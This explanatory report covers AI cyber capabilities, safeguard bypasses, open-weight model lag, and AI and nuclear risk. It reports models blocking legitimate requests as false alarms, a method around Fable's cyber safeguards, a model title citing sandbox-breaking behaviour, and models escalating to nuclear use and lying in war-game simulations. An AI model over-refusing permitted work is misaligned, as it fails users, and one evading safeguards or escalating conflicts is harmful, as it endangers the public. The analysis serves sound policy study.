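Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing programs that exploit a flaw, and an older Claude model answers instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of Fable 5.1's extra blocks were false alarms, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figures.

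Anthropic also lets business customers use Mythos 5.2 inside a product that scans code for flaws, even if they have not joined the security programme. Restricting what people can do with a model is an alternative to checking who they are, and it still works if a vetted organisation has a dishonest employee.

This practice began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies, a bank, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that defenders would have a head start. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

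Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

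The government gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials apparently knew of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Researchers at Amazon had discovered the method. The government cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders first and lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added a filter that it said stopped the method more than 99% of the time, though with more false alarms in ordinary programming.

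Before the launch, testers spent thousands of hours looking for a single method that would defeat all of Fable's cyber safeguards, and they found none. Amazon's researchers found a narrower gap within days of the launch. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. But the company could withdraw the model the same day and repair the filter within three weeks, which nobody can do with a model that people have downloaded.

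### Guarding the parameters

A model's parameters are stored as a very large file, and a thief needs only one complete copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. A company at the lowest level can stop amateurs, and one at the third level can stop criminal gangs and many dishonest insiders. The fifth level, which RAND thought was still out of reach, would withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states.

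Companies can keep fewer copies of a model's parameters, give fewer people access to them, and watch for employees behaving suspiciously. They can also limit how fast data leaves the secure network. If the parameters take up two terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit barely affects customers, because text answers are tiny.

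These measures make theft by ordinary criminals unlikely, but a hostile intelligence service may still succeed. It would probably keep what it stole to itself, so theft matters more for rivalry between states than for crime. Most criminals who want a strong model without safeguards can wait for an open-weight one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first reached Kimi's score on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters, and it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

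The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated it at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, so open-weight models had come close but not caught up six months after Anthropic restricted it. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

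Other estimates are similar:

| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber | UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | UK AI Security Institute | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. All these figures also count from a closed model's release, and companies often have stronger unreleased models.

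GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If open-weight models stay as far behind in hacking as they are now, one will match Astra's hacking ability around May or June 2027. That model may have very weak safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful cyber and biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

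### Cheaper every month

AI abilities also spread as they get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold to a thousandfold.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on the simulated network cost $168. If the price of hacking fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. This would matter little to a state that wants one particular secret, but a criminal who attacks a thousand companies hoping to break into a few would save most of a $168,000 budget.

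Open-weight models are often already cheaper to run than closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

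Falling prices matter much less for biological weapons, because the bill for the model is a small part of an attacker's costs.

### What defenders could do in six months

The lag gives defenders time to prepare while only closed models have a dangerous ability. They get longer if a company lets them use a model before its release. Six months is enough for an organisation to do a good deal, as a hospital's security team might:

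- **Month 1:** List every computer and program the hospital uses, including forgotten ones, and disconnect from the internet whatever does not need it.
- **Months 2 and 3:** Install all outstanding updates, replace exposed passwords and require a second proof of identity at login.
- **Months 4 and 5:** Divide the network, so that an intruder on a reception computer cannot reach the scanners, and isolate machines whose makers no longer update them.
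- **Month 6:** Practise restoring everything from backups, and agree who may shut a system down for an urgent update.

Much of this plan needs no AI, and several of the steps limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. These steps would also help against the attackers of late 2026, who mostly used familiar weaknesses. The obstacle is usually a shortage of money and staff, since a hospital has to keep treating patients while it makes the changes.

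Software makers have a harder job, because they have to repair the flaws that the new models find. By June, the roughly 50 original partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports. Repairs have been much slower. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record five months after the project began:

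| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's findings | 26,153 | 100% |
| Entered in the public record | 2,736 | 10.5% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 2,096 | 8% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |

Some findings will turn out to be false alarms or trivial, and Anthropic had already withdrawn 245. Even so, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the flaws it had reported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a person has to check each report before changing software that millions of people use.

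Each new model also finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Pogorelec's publication that every round of scanning had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser, yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had. So defenders who fix the flaws found by one model have to start again with the next. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the nearly exponential rise in reported flaws will take a long time to level off.

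Publishing a repair creates a second, much shorter deadline, because attackers can use the repair to build a working attack before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox repairs for about $1,000 each. Six months of preparation helps here only if it enables software makers to deliver updates within days.

Defenders can do less in that time against biological threats than against cyber threats. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could improve their screening of orders within six months, and governments could buy protective masks, but new vaccines and better ventilation in public buildings generally take longer. The length of the biological lag also can't be inferred from the cyber lag.

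### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one alternative is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out texts related to biological threats, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter first searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge the documents it had flagged.

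The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did just as well on unrelated ones. Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by the usual methods, which developers apply after the main training.

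In 2025, Anthropic similarly filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a small model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without noticeably damaging its other abilities.

Filtering dangerous documents out of a model's training data protects less well against someone who already has them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. These models were far smaller than frontier models, which may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering can also remove knowledge that a vaccine researcher would find useful.

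Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous viruses, but a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. Nobody knows how to filter out that knowledge and still build a good programming assistant.

### The case for publishing

Open-weight models have large benefits, and AISI lists several alongside its warnings about the risks. Organisations can run the models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. Independent researchers can study their inner workings, which they cannot do through a company's website, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this access.

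Defenders also need open-weight models. A hospital may be forbidden to send patient records to an outside company, but it can run an open-weight model on its own computers. A security researcher can also turn to one if Fable blocks legitimate requests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for open models on grounds of competition and independence. In September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Broadcasters in New Zealand have built speech models for the Māori language, which no large company had a commercial reason to serve, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works without a phone signal. These are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but weaker reasons to publish one that can break into a well-protected network, since the cassava model poses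 no such danger.

The argument for open weights based on power is stronger. In June 2026 one government's order cut off every Fable 5 user worldwide within hours, though most had done nothing wrong. Foreign ministries and companies that depended on the model had no say in the decision, but they could have kept using it if its weights had been open.

A ban on open-weight releases in one country would also have limited effect. Mozilla reports that the US government debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a ban on American releases would leave attackers with the stronger models and deprive some honest users of a domestic alternative.

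How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Another model at the level of GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they don't already have, but the first downloadable model to match GPT-6.2 Astra could give them a great deal. Its developer could test it with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and give defenders early access. The cyber lag is about six months, so delaying the release by three months would give defenders about nine months instead of six, provided no rival released a comparable model first.

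## Could AI make nuclear war more likely?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is part of the usual explanation, so the main worry about AI is that it could weaken this fear, or lead a state to fire its weapons too early for fear of losing them. AI could also mislead a government about whether an attack has begun, or give it bad advice about how to respond.

A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do unbearable damage in return, and the number it starts with matters much less. In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained how states protect this second-strike capability. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and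 China also move missiles around on large trucks. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably gained nothing.

Lalwani described three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications between leaders and their nuclear forces, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

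### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state hides ten missile launchers, and its rival has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35%. If better sensors raise the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of finding all ten is 90%.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 100 |
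|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last column shows why a worried state might build more launchers. An attacker also has to destroy the launchers it finds. If it finds each launcher 99% of the time but destroys only 95% of those it finds, its chance of destroying all ten falls from 90% to 54%.

The weakest assumption here is that the chances of finding each launcher are independent. If all ten launchers use the same camouflage, one advance in image recognition might expose them all. In the extreme case, where the attacker finds either all of them or none, a 90% chance of finding each launcher is also a 90% chance of finding all ten. Ten identical launchers may therefore protect a state much less than the table suggests, and a mixture of trucks, submarines and bombers protects it better.

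The two sides can also draw opposite conclusions from the same number. An attacker with a 35% chance of destroying every launcher faces a 65% risk of retaliation, which only a desperate government would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, sets out the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters for this reason. But the launchers' owner sees more than a one-in-three chance of losing them all, so it might prepare to fire at the first warning. That would make a crisis more dangerous even though nobody had planned to attack.

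Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argued that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising. They thought a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Their study for the RAND Corporation drew on three workshops in which specialists in AI and nuclear security looked ahead to 2040.

### Finding trucks and submarines

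States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, for example in concrete silos. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that advances in computing had undercut both methods, because more accurate missiles can destroy silos and better sensors can find hidden weapons. It concluded that the United States should avoid reducing its arsenal and should improve its counterforce abilities (those for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities). Following that advice would give Russia and China more reason to fear for their own weapons, which could worsen the security dilemma.

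AI could make it easier to track truck-mounted missile launchers by spotting them in satellite and drone images. But a launcher can move after it is last seen and before a warhead arrives. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn used, an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to be confident of destroying one launcher. At that rate, destroying 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads.

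An attacker could destroy each launcher with one or two warheads by firing accurate cruise missiles from close by. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional explosives might work, and a threat to use them is more credible than a threat to start a nuclear war. But the attacker would have to move its weapons close to the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them and might fire first. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons out of range. Inspectors can count these weapons, so limiting them is much easier than limiting software.

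Submarines are harder to find, Winter-Levy argued, because the ocean is huge, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and navies build submarines so quiet that two have sometimes collided underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that scan the surface for tiny wakes, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps, but covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and most cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances.

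States can also counter attempts to track their forces. A navy, for example, can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. At one of the RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because nearly all machine-learning systems can be fooled by inputs designed to deceive them. That weakness has persisted, but a state cannot be sure its decoys would work against a system it has never seen.

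The US Navy once had a temporary advantage of this kind. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it was at times quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that networks of sensors in such places could again give early warning of passing submarines. But a navy cannot safely attack unless it can follow all of the other side's submarines.

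Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. This forecast is plausible if AI improves sensors gradually, but less so if AI speeds up research in general, because countermeasures can take a long time to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first submarine in the US Navy's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take about a decade. A state could respond to a sudden breakthrough more quickly with decoys and new patrol routes.

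AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, argues that a large enough lead in AI could overcome these obstacles. It also shows that an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine and every mobile launcher within minutes, and stop its enemy from firing while the attack was on its way. Succeeding at only two of these tasks would achieve little. A disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States therefore looks unlikely in the near future. A state with few launchers and no reliable missile submarines has more to fear. Geist and Lohn noted that Russia and China worry that American technology for tracking a minor nuclear power's launchers could later threaten theirs.

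### Attacks on command, and the pressure to hurry

An attacker could try to stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of finding the weapons themselves. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, divides nuclear command into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and carrying them out. AI that schedules maintenance poses little danger, but false information about the situation could lead to a wrong launch decision. AI-assisted hacking could produce such information or cut off communications. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might attack command centres especially quickly.

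States have prepared for the loss of their leaders, which makes such an attack very risky. Near the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give lower-level commanders the authority to launch. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warns that a state attacking its enemy's algorithms must take care not to blind the enemy and trigger such a system. The danger also exists in a conventional war, because an attacker may target a network without knowing that nuclear forces also use it.

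AI might also shorten the time governments have to make decisions. If armies use it to choose targets and coordinate drones, a government could fear losing a conventional war before it has time to consider using nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this fear could encourage states to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, or to give commanders advance permission to fire. Both policies protect a state against sudden defeat but leave it less time to discover a mistake.

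Russia has already reacted to dangers that may never materialise. In 2015 its state television revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast and steer around defences on its own. Geist and Lohn thought Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation, because Russian leaders feared that American missile defences and precision weapons would defeat their other forces. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. Russia also returned to large missiles in fixed silos, which it would probably have to fire during an attack to avoid losing them. These decisions had several causes, of which AI was at most one, but they show that a state can adopt more dangerous weapons without proof that its old ones are vulnerable.

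The opposing argument is that governments have strong reasons to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that armed forces want equipment that works and leaders want to keep control of nuclear decisions. The US Air Force, for example, chose to keep a crew on board its new B-21 bomber. The article concludes that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to automate anything risky, while a state that expects to lose its weapons may accept a system it would otherwise reject. If so, the weakest nuclear powers are the most likely to take risks with AI.

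### What an alarm means

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system did not use machine learning, but anyone who had to act on a warning from AI would face a similar choice.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that the warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

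| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, a warning system that gives one about every 27 years would give one about every 2,700 years. But officers would have better grounds for believing each alarm, and fewer of them would doubt it, as Petrov did. The better system would still reduce the danger unless people became a hundred times as likely to act on a false alarm.

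The last row is more worrying. In a severe crisis, a well-informed officer should probably believe an alarm from the same mediocre system, even though it may be caused by the same fault as a false alarm on an ordinary day. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states afraid of losing their weapons would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. AI that helps one state track another's launchers could therefore make false alarms more dangerous, even if it isn't part of the warning system.

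A second, independent sensor makes warnings much more reliable. If satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. On an ordinary day, a double alarm would then mean a real attack about 99% of the time. This protection disappears if a single AI program interprets both sets of data, because one error in the program could produce both alarms.

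The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings as one of the opportunities AI offers. Geist and Lohn likewise thought that more reliable warning systems could relieve the pressure to launch quickly. But it is hard to know whether a system is reliable. There is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers have to use simulated ones, and a program that performs perfectly in simulation may misread something its designers didn't think of.

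An AI warning system can also miss a real attack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) lists both false alarms and missed attacks as risks of relying more on AI. Missed attacks matter for deterrence because an enemy that believed it could hide its missiles from the system might be tempted to strike, and could start a war even if that belief was wrong.

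Most participants in the RAND workshops expected the greatest danger soon after AI takes on a new task, before people know its faults. A long trial alongside the old system would reduce that danger. States that develop such systems in peacetime have time for one, but a state in a crisis may not wait.

### Asking a model what to do

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A human decision can still depend on AI, for example if a model summarises the intelligence or drafts the list of options. Researchers have therefore studied what language models recommend in simulated crises.

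Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete, but the study shaped much of the later research.

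In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The rates for each model were:

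| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

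All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising how Payne presented these results, points out that the game then ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to correct the mistake. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, so some of the smaller nuclear attacks may also have been unintended.

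The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who showed restraint therefore lost territory automatically, whereas in a real crisis restraint can bring allies, time or a settlement. The rules don't fully explain the escalation, though, because when GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

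In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a small test of whether the game or the model causes escalation. Their AI players, which wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, found peaceful ways out of a border crisis, even when one side got additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so the results justify a proper experiment but not much more.

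Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. The best-known books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, and to deter adversaries, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Their private doubts rarely appear in training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on that literature.

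### Threats are common, but use is rare

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found less dramatic results. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios, about half of which involved escalation in a crisis. It varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

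These results are closer to Payne's than they appear, because Payne counted whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. Repetition can therefore explain much of the 95%. The rest probably comes from Payne's rules and deadlines, and from how each side reacted to the other.

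The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrine rather than bias.

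Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their study cannot show whether a general would have been more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a simulated conflict between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the others, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or just to make a decision. The models also failed to reflect how the players' backgrounds would affect their choices.

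Simulated choices may also predict real advice badly because models respond differently when a decision is called a game. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An AI adviser in a defence ministry would also have different instructions, documents and training from the public models in these studies.

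The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war, and even weaker evidence of what human leaders would do. They are better evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a stated goal or the language of the question. A government that tests a model only under calm conditions learns little about how the model would behave in a crisis.

### Would people follow the advice?

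The harm from bad AI advice depends partly on whether people follow it. People may trust a machine's answer too much and stop looking for errors (automation bias), or reject its advice even when it is good (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), giving invented national security tasks to 9,000 people in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. Automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore leave an official more prone to automation bias than no introduction at all.

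Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets had a more accurate view of what AI could do and were less prone to automation bias. But reducing that bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so an army may have to train against each separately. Cadets answering a survey are also under far less pressure than a president with a few minutes to decide, and a president may have no military training.

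People could gradually become less cautious about AI as they get used to it. At the RAND workshops, some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a nuclear decision, while others could easily see themselves getting used to it. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea. Geist and Lohn warned that AI's success at everyday tasks might give people confidence in it that is not justified in nuclear war. People can check whether a model has planned a good route or written a working program, but they have no record of nuclear crises in which leaders followed a model's advice.

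One simple precaution would be to ask the model the same question several times. An official who asks once sees only one answer, with a confident explanation. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, asking five times would have produced conflicting answers to more than half of the escalation questions. Such conflicts would warn the official that the model does not reliably give the same advice, though consistent advice could still be bad.

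## Would a lead in AI let one state dominate, and would rivals attack to prevent it?

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it is so much more powerful than its rivals that it could impose its will on all of them. The United States perhaps came closest between 1945 and 1949, when no other state had nuclear weapons, yet it could not make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe. Some researchers and officials think AI could produce a much larger lead. A rival government that agreed might attack before the lead became permanent, even if the prediction was wrong.

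### From a small lead to a large one

The argument begins with AI research. Models already do some of this work, and if they could do all of it, a developer could run far more automated researchers than it could hire human ones. Each better model would speed up work on the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. This could lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research.

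A lead of a few months would matter much more if automated research sped up AI progress. Suppose two countries are six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research makes capability double every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. Nobody has a good scale for capability, so these numbers only illustrate how faster progress can widen the gap even if the follower stays six months behind.

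The leader would still have to turn better AI into military power. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models attacks on AI infrastructure, describes two ways to overcome nuclear deterrence. The leader could invent a weapon or defence that prevents retaliation, or it could outbuild its rival, for example by making a thousand interceptors for every enemy missile (400,000 interceptors against 400 missiles).

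Such numbers are conceivable only if AI and robots make an economy grow faster than any country's ever has. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years.

### Chips, copies and factories

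Automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, so a million of them might spend much of their time waiting for chips to become available. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* acknowledges that this shortage could prevent an intelligence explosion altogether. It also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the United States has a large advantage, because China has only about 14% of the world's AI computing power.

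Followers can also copy the leader. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones through published results, leaked secrets and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public closed ones. But a leader that stopped releasing its strongest models would be harder to copy, and if capability doubled every month, a follower only three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capability.

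Historically, using a technology widely seems to have mattered more to national power than inventing it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change the balance of power over decades as they spread through an economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine-made, interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers.

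Ding's cases involve technologies that people had to learn to use, whereas AI that could do an engineer's job might speed up its own adoption. An army might also need AI for only a few tasks, such as hacking, to gain a temporary advantage. The historical evidence is therefore stronger against sudden economic dominance than against a temporary military advantage.

Bauschard (2026) stresses in *The Race to What?* that weapons also need factories. A country that has designed an excellent drone must still find the minerals, make the parts, train the crews and move everything to the war. China's large manufacturing industry could matter more here than an American lead in models. Nuclear weapons are an even bigger obstacle to dominance, since a disarming strike on a major nuclear power looks unlikely in the near future.

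These obstacles make a decisive advantage unlikely with anything close to present AI. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because one system might overcome several of them at once. A system good enough to automate AI research might also find ways to build factories faster or track submarines better. The case for dominance therefore depends mostly on whether AI progress becomes explosive and whether it stays inside one country for long enough.

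### A lead in what?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he says, China could take the lead and use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

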